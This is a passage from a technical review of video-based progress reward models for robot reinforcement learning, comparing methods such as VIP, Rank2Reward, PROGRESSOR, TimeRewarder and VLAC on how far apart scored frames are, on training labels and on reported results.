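This avoids the hardest part of frame-by-frame scoring, measuring how much changed in a fifteenth of a second. The system only has to recognise a landmark about a second further along the route. Small errors have no effect unless they push the similarity across the threshold, and the agent can take as long as it needs to reach each checkpoint. Since it must collect them roughly in order, it can't be rewarded twice for the same one by going in circles. A false match still earns a reward, though, and moves the agent's target forward.

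Checkpoints make credit assignment harder. The block video would have 12 checkpoints, and all the movements between one checkpoint and the next would lead to a single reward. An arm that drops the block keeps the rewards it has already received and loses only time. The reward also depends on which checkpoint the agent reached last, which the current image doesn't show. Aytar and colleagues deal with this by giving the agent its similarity to the next two checkpoints as an extra input.

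They tested the method on three Atari games in which points are so rare that ordinary agents learn almost nothing. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the first points come after about 100 steps. The table compares the method's average scores with those of DQfD, an earlier method that needs the demonstrator's actions and rewards as well as video.

| | *Montezuma's Revenge* | *Pitfall!* | *Private Eye* |
|---|---|---|---|
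| DQfD | 4,660 | 57 | 42,457 |
| Average human | 4,743 | 6,464 | 69,571 |
| Checkpoint rewards only | 37,233 | 54,912 | 98,213 |
| Checkpoint rewards and game points | 58,175 | 76,813 | 98,763 |

Checkpoints alone were not enough. When the system compared raw pixels instead of embeddings, the agent reached about 17,000 points in *Private Eye* and made no progress in the other two games. As with the class boundaries, the paper reports no alternative to the 16-frame spacing, so it doesn't show whether another spacing would have worked better than one checkpoint per second.

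The agent beat the average human in all three games without seeing the points. But following one recorded route suits a game whose rooms never change. If the block starts in a different place in each attempt, the robot's images will match a single recording less well.

### VIP: neighbouring frames and a goal

*Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training* (Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) introduces VIP, a method meant to produce one embedding that works for many robot tasks without any video of those tasks. VIP trains on about 72,000 short clips of people doing everyday things. To specify a new task, the user supplies a goal image, such as a picture of the block in the bowl.

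Each training example is a random stretch of a clip. VIP uses its first frame, its last frame and two neighbouring frames in between, and treats the last frame as the goal. Let d(o) be the distance between the embeddings of frame o and the goal. Training pulls the first frame towards the goal and pushes the neighbouring frames towards the relation

d(oₖ) = 1 + γ d(oₖ₊₁).

A frame one step before the goal should therefore have a distance of 1, a frame two steps before it 1 + γ, and so on. The distance counts the remaining steps, with a discount for those further from the goal. Distances between widely separated frames are not labelled, so the network has to infer them from the relations between frames one step apart and the link between the first frame and the goal. The clips are 10 to 150 frames long, so no training example spans more than 150 frames.

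VIP rewards a movement by the decrease in d, the embedding distance to the goal image, from one frame to the next. It is thus a per-frame progress model with a scoring gap of one frame and the goal image as its anchor frame. Ma and colleagues show that this decrease equals a shaping term plus a small penalty, (1 − γ)d, for the distance that remains. The shaping term can't change the best policy, but "best" here means best at reducing the embedding distance, which is the same as completing the task only if that distance correctly measures progress on the task.

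VIP's training ties each frame's distance to the goal to the next frame's, which encourages neighbouring frames to share their errors and makes one-frame rewards less noisy. In a small test on demonstrations of a single task, the distance to the goal fell smoothly with VIP, while a time-contrastive embedding produced many local minima, where the robot would have to move away from the goal before getting closer. Ma and colleagues also counted "bumps" in human and robot videos, meaning steps in which the distance to the goal rises. VIP had far fewer than the other embeddings tested, including R3M, which combines time-contrastive training with language descriptions. On the robot videos, VIP produced about 20% more small positive rewards than R3M and almost no extreme ones.

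Even a perfect VIP distance would give smaller rewards to steps further from the goal. By the relation above, a step that starts K frames from the goal reduces the distance by γ^(K−1). If γ is 0.99, for example, the reward is 1 for the last step of a 150-frame clip and about 0.2 for the first. If the error in the scores is the same throughout, rewards early in a task are the least reliable.

In a simulated kitchen, Ma and colleagues used a planner that tried sequences of movements and kept those with the highest reward. When they gave the planner more sequences to try, its success rate with VIP rose to 44%. With the other embeddings it often fell, probably because a more thorough search finds more sequences that the reward wrongly scores highly. In reinforcement learning, agents trained with VIP's reward reached a 40% success rate, while agents rewarded only for success solved none of the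 tasks.

They also tested VIP on a real arm with about 20 demonstrations per task. The arm imitated the demonstrations, and the reward set the weight of each recorded movement. This raised success from 50% to 100% for closing a drawer, from 50% to 90% for pushing a bottle, from 10% to 60% for placing a toy melon and from 20% to 90% for folding a towel. Each figure comes from only 10 attempts, but success rose in all four tasks, which suggests that one-frame differences can pick out the important movements in good demonstrations.

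Robots that learn by trial and error produce many images unlike any demonstration. Biza, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *On-Robot Reinforcement Learning with Goal-Contrastive Rewards*, found that a model trained with VIP's loss gave a high value when the arm reached the goal pose without having picked up the cube. This pose is easier to reach than the real goal, so a learning robot tends to find it. Further VIP training on the robot's new data was not enough to fix this, so they added a loss that pushes the final frames of failed attempts away from the goal image. A different scoring gap would not have helped, because the total reward would still depend on the last score, which was wrong.

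### Rank2Reward: which frame comes later

VIP's distances count frames, so they depend on how fast the person in the video moved. Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024), in *Rank2Reward*, avoid this by discarding the size of the gap. Their network gives each frame a score u, and the probability that frame i comes later than frame j is

e^(uᵢ) / (e^(uᵢ) + e^(uⱼ)).

Training raises this probability for pairs in which i comes later. The label is the same whether the frames are 2 or 150 apart, so a slow demonstrator and a fast one produce the same labels for the same sequence of events.

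Rank2Reward's training objective and algorithm both draw two frames from the same demonstration, with no limit on the distance between them. If every pair is equally likely, two frames of the 200-frame block video are on average 67 frames apart, and only 1% of the pairs are neighbours. The network therefore learns mostly from easy comparisons. It learns to order frames that are close together indirectly, by fitting one scale to all the pairs.

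For the reward, Yang and colleagues compare each frame with the start of the attempt, whose score they set to zero. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the current frame comes later than the start,

log(1 / (1 + e^(−u))).

The anchor frame is the start of the attempt, and the reward becomes less sensitive to progress as the attempt goes on. The reward improves by 0.38, from −0.69 to −0.31, when u rises from 0 to 1, but by only 0.04 when u rises from 3 to 5. A network that ranked frames with complete certainty would give almost the same reward to every frame after the first, since they all come later than the start, so the reward guides the robot only because the ranking is gradual and somewhat uncertain.

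Also unlike in VIP, the robot's reward at every step is this quantity itself rather than the change in it. A useful movement raises later rewards while its effect lasts, and dropping the block lowers them until the arm recovers. Like other long gaps, the gap to the start doesn't make single actions easier to judge.

The ranking network is trained only on successful demonstrations and can be badly wrong in situations they don't cover. In a small maze, it gave high scores to areas the demonstrations never reached, and always moving towards a higher score did not lead to the exit. Yang and colleagues therefore train a second network to distinguish demonstration frames from the robot's own and add its output to the reward. This keeps the robot close to the demonstrations.

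Rank2Reward compared its full method on a real arm with GAIL, an older method whose reward comes only from the second kind of network. GAIL learned to reach and push but failed to open a drawer or push an object around an obstacle. With the ranking added, the arm learned both of these tasks within two hours. In a sweeping task, GAIL left 60% of the objects on the table, while Rank2Reward left none. Results in simulation were more mixed. Rank2Reward showed clear gains on four of eight tasks, but a rival method did better on two.

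Labels that record only the order of frames solve the problem of different speeds but, like other time labels, do not show when progress is lost. Yang and colleagues also had to train a separate model for each task, and they report that the second network is sensitive to background changes.

### PROGRESSOR: a position between start and goal

Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, in *PROGRESSOR* (2025), use a single model for many tasks by telling it where the task begins and ends. The model receives a start frame i, a current frame j and a goal frame g, and it estimates how far along the current frame is. In training, all three come from random positions in the same video, and the label is

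(j − i) / (g − i).

In the block video, frame 100 is labelled 0.5 when the start and goal are frames 0 and 200, and also when they are frames 90 and 110. A label difference of 0.1 covers 20 frames in the longer stretch and two in the shorter one, so the same model learns from both coarse and fine comparisons. For training on kitchen videos, Ayalew and colleagues let the start and goal be up to 2,000 frames apart.

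The model predicts a bell curve instead of a single number, and the label is also a bell curve. The label's width is one frame's share of the stretch, 1/(g − i), or a fixed minimum if that is larger. Without the minimum, a stretch of 2,000 frames would require the model to be accurate to a two-thousandth of the task. Ayalew and colleagues found that relaxing this requirement for long stretches made training more robust.

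As in Rank2Reward, the reward at each step is based on the robot's estimated position, not the change in that position. A penalty is subtracted when the predicted curve is wide, so the robot receives less reward where the prediction is uncertain. Because the reward is mostly positive, an arm that hovers at 0.9 can collect more than one that finishes if success ends the attempt. If the attempt has a fixed length, the arm collects the most by finishing and staying there.

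To keep the robot near the demonstrations, Ayalew and colleagues continue training PROGRESSOR on the robot's own frames during reinforcement learning, rather than adding a second network. The target for these frames is 0.9 times the model's current estimate. This lowers the scores of unfamiliar images, while continued training on demonstrations keeps the correct scores from falling. The correction helped most in simulated door-opening and hammering. In a simple reaching task, performance declined later in training, possibly because the correction also lowered the rewards for attempts that were already good.

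PROGRESSOR outperformed every other method tested after only 10% of the training on two of the six simulated tasks, opening a drawer and hammering. On a real robot arm, half of the 40 demonstrations for each task were failures, and the reward had to give more weight to the useful parts. PROGRESSOR did better on average than VIP and R3M, although all three were trained on the same kitchen videos.

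Ayalew and colleagues object that time-contrastive training can be sensitive to the frame rate, and they present their own method, PROGRESSOR, as independent of it. The objection is plausible, because a window of two frames lasts 0.2 seconds at 10 frames per second and 0.07 seconds at 30. Aytar and colleagues' classes have the same weakness because they are defined by numbers of frames. VIP is also sensitive to the frame rate. With γ at 0.99, a moment 10 seconds before the goal has an ideal distance of 63 at 10 frames per second and 95 at 30. PROGRESSOR's labels don't change, because tripling the frame rate triples both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction.

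But they make the objection in one sentence and don't test it. Time-contrastive training did fail on all six of their simulated tasks, but they attribute this to the difference between demonstrations and the robot's own behaviour. Sermanet and colleagues also defined their window in seconds, so a designer who converts seconds to frames correctly can change the frame rate without changing the window. The speed of the motion is harder to correct for. If one person moves the block twice as fast as another, 0.2 seconds covers twice as much of the task. PROGRESSOR's fraction also cancels this difference in speed, provided that the whole video is faster by the same factor, but it doesn't correct the labels for pauses or drops.

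Ayalew and colleagues acknowledge that they assume steady progress and that this won't hold for every task. They suggest that a future model could allow for repeated motion or predict several possible positions at once.

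## TimeRewarder: training on all gaps, scoring neighbouring frames

TimeRewarder, which Liu and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, trains its pair judge on two frames of a demonstration at any distance, from direct neighbours to the first and last frame. During reinforcement learning, it uses the same judge to compare only neighbouring frames and rewards the robot for the change between them. Rank2Reward and PROGRESSOR also learn from frames at many distances, but neither rewards this change. TimeRewarder beat its rivals on nine of ten simulated tasks, even though a scoring gap of one frame should be the worst choice according to the argument about noise.

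### The label and its sign

For two frames u and v from a demonstration with T frames, the label is

d = (v − u)/(T − 1).

In a 100-frame video, the pair (20, 50) gets 30/99, or about 0.30, and a pair one frame forward gets 1/99, or about 0.0101. As in PROGRESSOR, the division cancels a constant difference in speed between demonstrators. Unlike VIP and PROGRESSOR, TimeRewarder needs no goal image.

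The two frames can come in either order. If v is the earlier frame, d is negative, so frames 20 and 50 give +0.30 when v is frame 50 and −0.30 when v is frame 20. Liu and colleagues call this implicit negative sampling. The reversed pairs stand in for failures, which the demonstrations don't contain.

The judge needs backward pairs so that it doesn't reward an arm for standing still. With forward pairs only, every label is at least 1/99, so a judge that fits its labels would output at least 0.01 for two identical images. That is the reward per frame for an arm working at the demonstrator's pace, so an arm that did nothing for 99 frames would get the reward for a whole task. With both orders in the training data, two frames that look the same are labelled +0.01 as often as −0.01, and the best prediction is zero.

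Reversed pairs also train the judge to recognise lost progress, and long gaps help it recognise large losses. Suppose that in the 200-frame block video the gripper picks up the block at frame 50 and drops it at frame 70, and the block lands where it started. The frames just before and after the drop are neighbours, but they look roughly like frames 70 and 50 of a good demonstration, so the robot has lost about twenty frames of progress in a single step. A judge trained on that pair in reverse has been given the label −20/199, or about −0.10. A judge trained only on neighbours has been given only the labels +0.005 and −0.005, and never for two images that differ so much. Long training gaps are therefore useful even to a system that scores one frame at a time.

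This works only when the loss of progress looks like a demonstration played backwards. If the block lands on the floor beside the table, no demonstration contains a similar image, and the model has to generalise.

### Sampling gaps in proportion to 1/Δ

A 100-frame video contains 4,950 pairs of frames, and only 99 of them are neighbours. To give the judge enough practice on the comparisons it will make later, Liu and colleagues draw the gap Δ = |v − u| with probability

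P(Δ) ∝ 1/Δ, for Δ from 1 to T − 1.

For T = 100, the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., 1/99 add up to about 5.18, so a gap of one frame has a probability of 1/5.18, or 19%. The first ten weights add up to 2.93, so 57% of the pairs are at most ten frames apart. The mean gap is 99/5.18, or about 19 frames, because each of the 99 gaps contributes Δ × 1/Δ = 1 to the sum before it is divided by 5.18.

In an ablation (an experiment that removes one component to measure its effect), TimeRewarder replaced this rule with "uniform sampling". The paper doesn't specify whether this makes every gap equally likely or every pair of frames equally likely. The two differ because a video contains many more pairs with short gaps than with long ones.

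| Sampling rule, T = 100 | One frame apart | At most ten apart | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to 1/Δ | 19% | 57% | 19 frames |
| Every pair equally likely | 2% | 19% | 34 frames |
| Every gap equally likely | 1% | 10% | 50 frames |

Under either reading, uniform sampling trains the judge on neighbouring frames at most about a tenth as often as the 1/Δ rule does. Training runs for 100 rounds of 10,000 pairs each, or a million pairs in total. If a task's 100 demonstrations had 100 frames each, they would contain 19,800 neighbouring pairs, counting both orders. The judge would train on each of these about ten times under the 1/Δ rule, and once or less under uniform sampling.

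The rule also spreads the remaining pairs evenly across scales. Gaps of 2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63 frames each receive between 14% and 16% of the pairs. Aytar and colleagues wanted a similar spread from their six distance classes, but had to choose the boundaries by hand. Changing the frame rate has only a mild effect on how far apart in time the pairs are. In the 20-second block video, half of the pairs are at most one second apart at 10 frames per second, compared with 57% at 30 frames per second.

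### How 20 bins express a hundredth

The judge outputs 20 numbers instead of one, because Liu and colleagues divide the range from −1 to 1 into 20 bins, each 0.1 wide. A one-frame change in a 100-frame video is a tenth of a bin's width, so a judge that only picked a bin could not distinguish a gain of one frame from a gain of nine.

They avoid this with a two-hot label, which divides its weight between the two nearest bins so that the weighted average equals d. The bins on either side of zero have their centres at −0.05 and +0.05. For one frame forward, the label puts 60% on the upper bin and 40% on the lower one, because

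0.6 × 0.05 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.01.

No change is split evenly between the two bins nearest zero, and a step one frame backwards puts 60% on the negative bin and 40% on the positive one. The network learns to output these percentages as probabilities, and the reward is the average of the bin centres, weighted by the network's probabilities.

The judge can therefore score changes smaller than a bin's width, but only if its probabilities are accurate enough. If the network puts 50% on each of two bins where 60% and 40% would be right, the whole one-frame change disappears. Results changed little when Liu and colleagues tried 10 and 30 bins on two tasks, which fits this account.

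Replacing the bins with a single-number prediction of d caused large drops on two tasks, lifting a basketball into a basket and taking a ring off a peg. Both tasks have a long set-up followed by a short decisive movement, and Liu and colleagues argue that a single-number output smooths over that movement. This is hard to confirm from the labels, because they rise by the same amount in every frame, decisive or not. With the usual squared error, both kinds of output would also have the same ideal answer, the average label for a given pair of images. The bins probably help by bringing training closer to that ideal.

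### Rewards and results in simulation

At each step the robot receives

r = d̂(oₜ, oₜ₊₁) + α × success(oₜ),

where d̂ is the judge's output for two neighbouring frames, and success is 1 if the task is complete and 0 otherwise. Liu and colleagues set α to ten times the largest progress reward in the first 100 attempts. Fixed values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 worked about as well on the three tasks where they tried them.

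The experiments use Meta-World, a simulated robot arm with a standard set of tasks. Liu and colleagues chose ten, including pressing a button, opening a drawer and pushing a kettle with a stick. For each task they trained a separate judge on 100 videos of a scripted controller. They varied the starting positions of the arm and the objects more widely than usual, so that the arm could not do well by matching the pixels of one demonstration. The arm had 200,000 interactions with the simulator to learn each task. They repeated every run with eight random seeds and used the same learning algorithm, DrQ-v2, for all the rewards they compared.

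TimeRewarder learned fastest and reached the highest final success rate on nine of the ten tasks, and Liu and colleagues describe its success on nine tasks as nearly perfect. VIP, Rank2Reward and PROGRESSOR all did worse overall, although they started from the same pretrained image network. On nine tasks TimeRewarder also beat Meta-World's own dense reward, which is hand-written and has access to the objects' exact positions. Liu and colleagues think this reward gives too little feedback before the arm touches anything. The paper reports success rates only as learning curves, even in the appendix, so the margins are hard to quantify.

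Liu and colleagues report an average value-order correlation of 0.98 over ten tasks, with 100 unseen demonstrations per task. Scores range from 0.89, for opening a drawer, to 1.00. VIP averages 0.82. GVL, which has a general vision-language model infer the order of shuffled frames, averages 0.81, but on five test videos per task. These are clean demonstrations, on which a model that only tracked elapsed time would score perfectly, so the figures don't establish that TimeRewarder can recognise a failure.

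Two failed attempts give some evidence that it can. In one, the gripper closes on the basketball but never lifts it. TimeRewarder's progress estimate rises for the grasp, then stays below that of a successful attempt. In the other, the arm makes the motions of opening a window without touching the handle. VIP's estimate rises anyway, because the images look similar to those of a successful attempt, but TimeRewarder's doesn't. Liu and colleagues picked these attempts as illustrations, so they are little evidence of how often TimeRewarder gets such cases right.

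The success signal adds an incentive to finish the task, which the progress reward lacks because time labels give the last frame no special importance. An arm that stops five frames before the end of a 100-frame task has already earned about 95% of the progress reward, and each remaining frame adds only 0.01. An arm can still learn some tasks without the success signal. Liu and colleagues trained one to push a cube in a second simulator, ManiSkill3, using only the learned rewards, and TimeRewarder again performed strongly.

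In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the judge for three Meta-World tasks on one simulated demonstration and 20 videos of people doing the same task with real objects. Combining the two sources worked much better than using either alone. Human hands move at a different pace from the simulated arm, so dividing by video length probably helped.

### What the ablations changed

Uniform sampling lowered performance on pushing the kettle with a stick and on opening the window. Liu and colleagues explain that both tasks require precise contact, so the reward model has to detect small, local changes. The result supports training on short gaps when the model will score short gaps. It doesn't show that short gaps are the best ones to score, because every experiment used a scoring gap of one frame. A model trained on longer gaps and used to score longer gaps might have done as well.

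Removing the reversed pairs sharply reduced performance on stick-push and basketball. In both tasks the arm often fails to grasp the object, and without reversed pairs the model scored these failures as partial success. Liu and colleagues also added reversed examples to PROGRESSOR, which is normally given a current frame that falls between the start and the goal. This helped with closing a window and opening a drawer, but PROGRESSOR still did much worse than TimeRewarder on basketball and stick-push.

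TimeRewarder attributes PROGRESSOR's problems to the structure of its labels. Each label gives the current frame's position as a fraction of the distance from the start frame to the goal frame. If the start and goal are one frame apart and the current frame is 50 frames before the start, the label is −50. A gain can therefore never exceed 1, while a loss can be almost as large as the number of frames in the video. In TimeRewarder, the labels for a movement and its reverse always have the same size.

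Another variant used the anchor-frame method, which always compares the current frame with the first frame of the attempt and rewards the rise in that estimate. This guarantees that rewards add up consistently, but the variant did worse than the full method. Part of the cause may be an unintended change in the training data. According to the paper's appendix, the variant kept the other components of the method, which include the 1/Δ rule. When every pair includes the first frame, that rule selects early frames more often. With 100 frames, half of the examples would come from frames 2 to 8 and only about 13% from the second half of the task. The judge would then have trained on few comparisons between the start and a nearly finished task, which are the ones an anchor makes difficult.

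A per-frame version also did worse. It predicted each frame's position in the video and used the difference between neighbouring predictions as the reward. Besides judging single frames instead of pairs, this version sampled frames evenly and had no reversed pairs, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these three changes.

### Why one-frame scoring worked here

Liu and colleagues did not vary the scoring gap, so any explanation of why a one-frame gap was enough is an interpretation. Several features of their set-up would make the noise less harmful than in the simple calculation.

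The first is the simulator, whose images have no camera noise or changing daylight, so two neighbouring frames differ only where something moved. The judge's errors on them should be highly correlated and mostly cancel. The earlier example used invented numbers, an error of 0.05 per frame and an average gain of 0.01. With those numbers, a one-frame comparison gets the sign right 56% of the time if the errors are independent and 92% of the time if their correlation is 0.99.

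This calculation assumes a model that scores each frame and subtracts, while TimeRewarder is a pair judge. But its architecture makes it behave much like a per-frame model. An image network turns each frame into 512 numbers separately, and the two descriptions meet only in a final linear layer, which multiplies them by fixed weights and adds the results. A simple way for such a layer to fit the labels is to read a position p from each frame and give the bin with centre c the score

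2βc(p_v − p_u) − βc²,

where β sets how narrow the prediction is. Apart from a term that is the same for every bin, and therefore has no effect on the probabilities, this equals −β(c − (p_v − p_u))². The result is approximately a bell curve centred on the difference between the two positions. Nothing forces the network to find this solution, but if it does, a misleading shadow that shifts both positions equally has no effect on the reward. The rewards also add up almost consistently, so going round in circles earns little.

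Each model was also trained on only one task, using 100 videos made by the same scripted controller. A script doesn't hesitate or hover the way a person does, so elapsed time is a better measure of progress in these videos than in most. A general model trained on thousands of tasks by many different operators would have noisier labels and less training on each scene.

The learner reduces the remaining noise. DrQ-v2 used three-step returns, which improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, if the judge's errors are independent. If the judge behaves like a per-frame model, the errors at the intermediate frames cancel and the factor is 3. The learner also stores up to 150,000 past steps and draws 512 of them for every update, so random errors in similar situations average out over time, but errors that recur whenever the judge scores the same scene do not.

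The success signal limits the damage from such repeated errors. If the judge scores a pose near the goal slightly too high, the arm may spend time there, but completing the task earns ten times the biggest progress reward from the early attempts. The arm only has to reach the goal occasionally during exploration for this larger reward to have an effect.

These conditions hold less well on a real robot. The paper uses real footage to train judges, but all of its reinforcement learning is in simulation. Its results are good evidence that one-frame scoring can work when the images are clean and the judge has specialised in one task, but much weaker evidence that it can work for a general judge scoring ordinary camera footage of a real arm.

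### When two moments look the same

Liu and colleagues say the method's main limitation is frequent back-and-forth motion. This motion affects one-frame rewards more than it may seem. In their drawer example, the attempt consists of the images o₀, o₁, o₂, o₃, o₁ and then the goal, with o₁ appearing twice because the hand passes the same spot twice.

Every step in this sequence is correct and should earn one unit of progress. But the image pair (o₁, o₂) appears in training with two labels, because o₂ is one step ahead of the first visit to o₁ and two steps behind the second. The judge's best prediction is the average of the two labels, which is −0.15 steps with 1/Δ sampling and every starting position equally likely. A movement that the task requires would therefore earn a small penalty. The step from o₃ back to o₁ would earn the same penalty, while the first and last steps would earn 2.15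 each instead of 1. The total is still the correct 5, so measuring progress over the whole attempt would not reveal the problem. If every pair were equally likely in training, the two penalties would be larger, at −0.5 each.

A longer scoring gap could avoid some of these penalties, but only if the compared frames happened to fall on either side of the ambiguous image. Liu and colleagues instead propose replacing each single frame with a window of recent frames, (oₜ₋ₖ, …, oₜ). In the drawer example, one additional frame is enough to distinguish the two visits to o₁, because the first follows o₀ and the second follows o₃.

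The necessary window length depends on the kind of repetition. If two moments differ only in the direction of movement, two or three frames are usually enough. If a robot has to wipe a table five times, the third stroke may look exactly like the fourth, so the judge needs either a counter or a memory that reaches back to the first stroke. Liu and colleagues mention loop counters and velocity as examples of the missing information, and they expect future models with memory or a hierarchy of subtasks to supply it. They did not test a window. Other researchers have since worked on models with memory, and Liang and colleagues list one from 2026, Robo-Dopamine 2.0, whose title describes it as "history-conditioned".

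## VLAC and the systems built on it: a fixed interval between scored frames

Whereas TimeRewarder trains a new judge for every task, VLAC, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, is a single pair judge meant for many tasks. It takes two images and a written instruction, such as "put the block in the bowl", and outputs how much closer to completion the task is in the second image. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, built it on InternVL, a general vision-language model, in versions with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. They trained it on more than 3,000 hours of video of people and about 1,200 hours of robot recordings. A version of the work, *A Generalist Pair-wise Progress Critic Model for Vision-Language-Action Robots*, appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. Several later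 systems take their progress signal from VLAC, and each required a choice of how far apart in time the two images should be.

### A label measured against what remains

For frame i of a successful video with T frames, and a second frame Δt frames later, the training label is

c = Δt/(T − i).

TimeRewarder divides the frame gap by the length of the whole video, but this formula divides it by the number of frames remaining. In the 200-frame block video, moving ten frames forward from frame 50 gives 10/150, or about 7%. A ten-frame step gives 20% from frame 150 and 100% from frame 190. The judge therefore needs information about how much of the attempt is left, but not about where it began.

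To get the overall progress v, on a scale from 0 to 1, Zhai and colleagues apply each score to the unfinished part of the task:

v_new = v_old + c(1 − v_old).

At frame 50, v is 0.25. A score of c = 10/150 adds 0.75 × 0.067, or 0.05, which brings v to 0.30, the correct value for frame 60. Each comparison multiplies the unfinished share, 1 − v, by 1 − c. If the scores are exact, the value of v at a given frame does not depend on the interval between frames.

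### Training pairs and frames that look alike

Zhai and colleagues space the training frames about 0.2 seconds apart. For each frame, they draw an offset Δt that can reach as far as either end of the video. They then build four examples by pairing the frame with its neighbour and with the frame at that offset, each in both orders. At least half of the pairs are therefore neighbours about 0.2 seconds apart, a much larger share than in TimeRewarder. Zhai and colleagues intend the mixture to teach both small steps and long-term progress, but they don't compare it with any other mixture.

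If two images differ by less than 1% in their pixels, the label is zero however far apart in time they are. Labels therefore no longer rise while the gripper hovers and nothing happens, as time-based labels did. Progress can still reach 1 after such a pause, because the last step of the video is labeled as 100% of the remaining progress.

But the filter measures pixel change, which does not always match progress. An arm swinging through empty space changes many pixels and keeps its positive label. Fingers closing on a small block may change less than 1% of the image, and the grasp is then labeled zero even though it is the decisive step of the task. Slow movements are also more likely to fall below the threshold when frames are 0.2 seconds apart than when they are one second apart. A judge trained on these labels may learn to score slow movement between close frames near zero, and a system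 that compared only close frames would then record almost no progress from such movement.

In 5% of the pairs, Zhai and colleagues replace the instruction with one from another task and set the label to zero, so that the model's scores depend on the text. They also train the model to output whether the task is finished, with "no" as the label for the first 80% of a video and "yes" for the last 5%.

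The user can add a recording of one successful attempt as a reference. On demonstrations from RT-1, a robot dataset that was not in the training data, adding a reference raised the 8-billion-parameter model's value-order correlation from 0.71 to 0.91 and cut the share of negative scores from 22% to 14%. Since these attempts succeed, most of the negative scores are probably mistakes. Zhai and colleagues also ran every video backwards, a test that a model tracking only elapsed time would fail. On a dataset with both successes and failures, the combined score for the two directions was 0.89 for successful attempts and 0.44 for failed ones. They don't give the interval between frames in these tests.

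### Reinforcement learning on real robots

The robot experiments used the 2-billion-parameter model as the policy and the 8-billion-parameter model as the judge. The four tasks were scooping rice, unfolding a mat, placing a bowl on a plate and sweeping rubbish into a bin. The policy first imitated nearly 100 attempts by a human operator, then improved through PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. VLAC supplied a reward for "each step" and decided when the task was done. The paper doesn't give the length of a step in seconds or report tests of other lengths.

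Success rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts. The final rates were 90% for sweeping, 80% for the bowl, 80% for the mat and 100% for the rice. When an operator also gave demonstrations for the situations where the robot kept failing, the rates were 100% for sweeping, the bowl and the rice, and 90% for the mat. Each rate comes from ten attempts, so one attempt changes it by 10 points.

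VLAC's reward is good enough for a real robot to learn from. The step-by-step reward's contribution is unknown because no run used only the task-completion signal.

Zhai and colleagues appear to use the raw score c as the reward, without converting it to overall progress. In that case the total reward depends on the interval even with a perfect judge. At one comparison per second, the 20-second block video earns

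1/20 + 1/19 + … + 1/2 + 1 ≈ 3.6.

At one comparison every 0.2 seconds, the total reward is about 5.2. The last second supplies 44% of that total, compared with 28% at one comparison per second. A designer who shortens the interval therefore shifts reward towards the end of the task, and would have to readjust any separate success bonus. Moving forward and then back gives a net loss at either interval. For example, with one comparison per second, going from second 10 to second 11 earns 1/10, and returning subtracts 1/9.

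### TT-VLA: a reward at every step

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, a different group from the one behind TimeRewarder, use VLAC to adjust a robot's policy in the middle of an attempt. Their system, TT-VLA, gives the reward

r_t = p_t − p_(t−1)

after every step, where p_t is VLAC's estimate of progress at step t. The reward covers one step, but the two images that VLAC compares may be much further apart. VLAC scores pairs, while p_t is a level of progress, and the paper describes p_t only as a function of the instruction and all the images so far. If VLAC compares each new image with the first one, the reward is the difference between two increasingly long comparisons. If it compares neighbours and adds up the results, the scoring gap really is one step.

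TT-VLA also sets the discount to zero, so each action is judged only by its immediate reward. No later rewards average out the noise, and an off-centre grasp is not penalised if it fails two seconds later. Liu and colleagues argue that a single attempt contains too little data to estimate long-term value. They compared their method with a learner that used an eight-step lookahead, testing both with OpenVLA, an open robot policy, on a simulated task with an unfamiliar table. Success was 57.08% with the immediate reward and 55.00% with the lookahead, a difference of five successes at 240 attempts each.

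They tested intervals of 1, 4, 8 and 16 steps between policy updates, and 8 worked best. But an update every eight steps still uses eight separate one-step rewards.

Compared with leaving the policy fixed, TT-VLA raised OpenVLA's average success from 36.4% to 39.8% on tasks with changed positions, from 39.8% to 41.9% on tasks with changed appearance, and from 38.6% to 41.5% on tasks with new objects or instructions. The gains are small, but OpenVLA improved on all 15 simulated tasks.

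### Sorting recorded attempts

*Retrieve-then-Steer* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) stores a robot's successful attempts and uses them to guide its later actions, without retraining the policy. It selects these attempts using progress scores from VLAC, which compares images a fixed interval Δ apart. The system accumulates the scores with the same formula as Zhai and colleagues. If the highest value passes a threshold, the system counts the attempt as a success and keeps only the part before that peak.

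The peak can only fall on a scored frame, so Δ limits how precisely the system can cut the recording. On ten long simulated tasks, the robot succeeded 94.4% of the time when the system cut stored attempts at the peak, compared with 91.8% with full attempts that VLAC had accepted and 92.4% without stored attempts. A shorter interval would place the cut more precisely, but it would also give the judge more chances to produce a false peak. Zhao and colleagues don't give a value for Δ in their description of the method, and their main experiments don't vary it.

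Of the attempts VLAC accepted, a reported 97.0% were real successes. It accepted 67.8% of all successes and had an overall accuracy of 67.6%. The 97.0% is less impressive than it sounds, because the three figures together imply that about 94% of the tested attempts were successes and that VLAC accepted around a third of the failures.

InternRobotics' *VLAC-Cut* divides a recorded attempt into segments in which the task advances or regresses. If a method cuts wherever the score changes sign, a short interval between frames can break a steady movement into many pieces, because small errors can flip the sign. A long interval can hide a brief loss of progress inside a segment that advances overall.

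### Milestone frames in EVOLVE-VLA

In *EVOLVE-VLA*, Bai, Gao and Shou (2025) train a robot policy in simulation with VLAC's progress estimate as the only reward. They found that comparing the first image of an attempt with the last was unreliable in long tasks, so their system saves a milestone frame at regular intervals, for example every 64 steps, and compares the current image with the latest milestone. With that interval, the gap is 6 steps at step 70 and 63 steps at step 127. The paper doesn't give the number of steps per second, but at 20 per second, 64 steps would take 3.2 seconds.

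At each milestone, the system updates the total in percent:

v_i = v_(i−1) + (100 − v_(i−1)) × c_i/100.

This is Zhai and colleagues' formula again. The comparisons between milestones serve to check whether the task is finished.

The final v becomes the reward for the whole attempt. The learning algorithm, GRPO, runs several attempts at the same task and reinforces the actions in attempts that score above the group's average. Although no comparison spans more than 64 steps, all the actions in an attempt share one reward. The milestones make the judge's estimate more accurate, but they don't improve credit assignment within the attempt.

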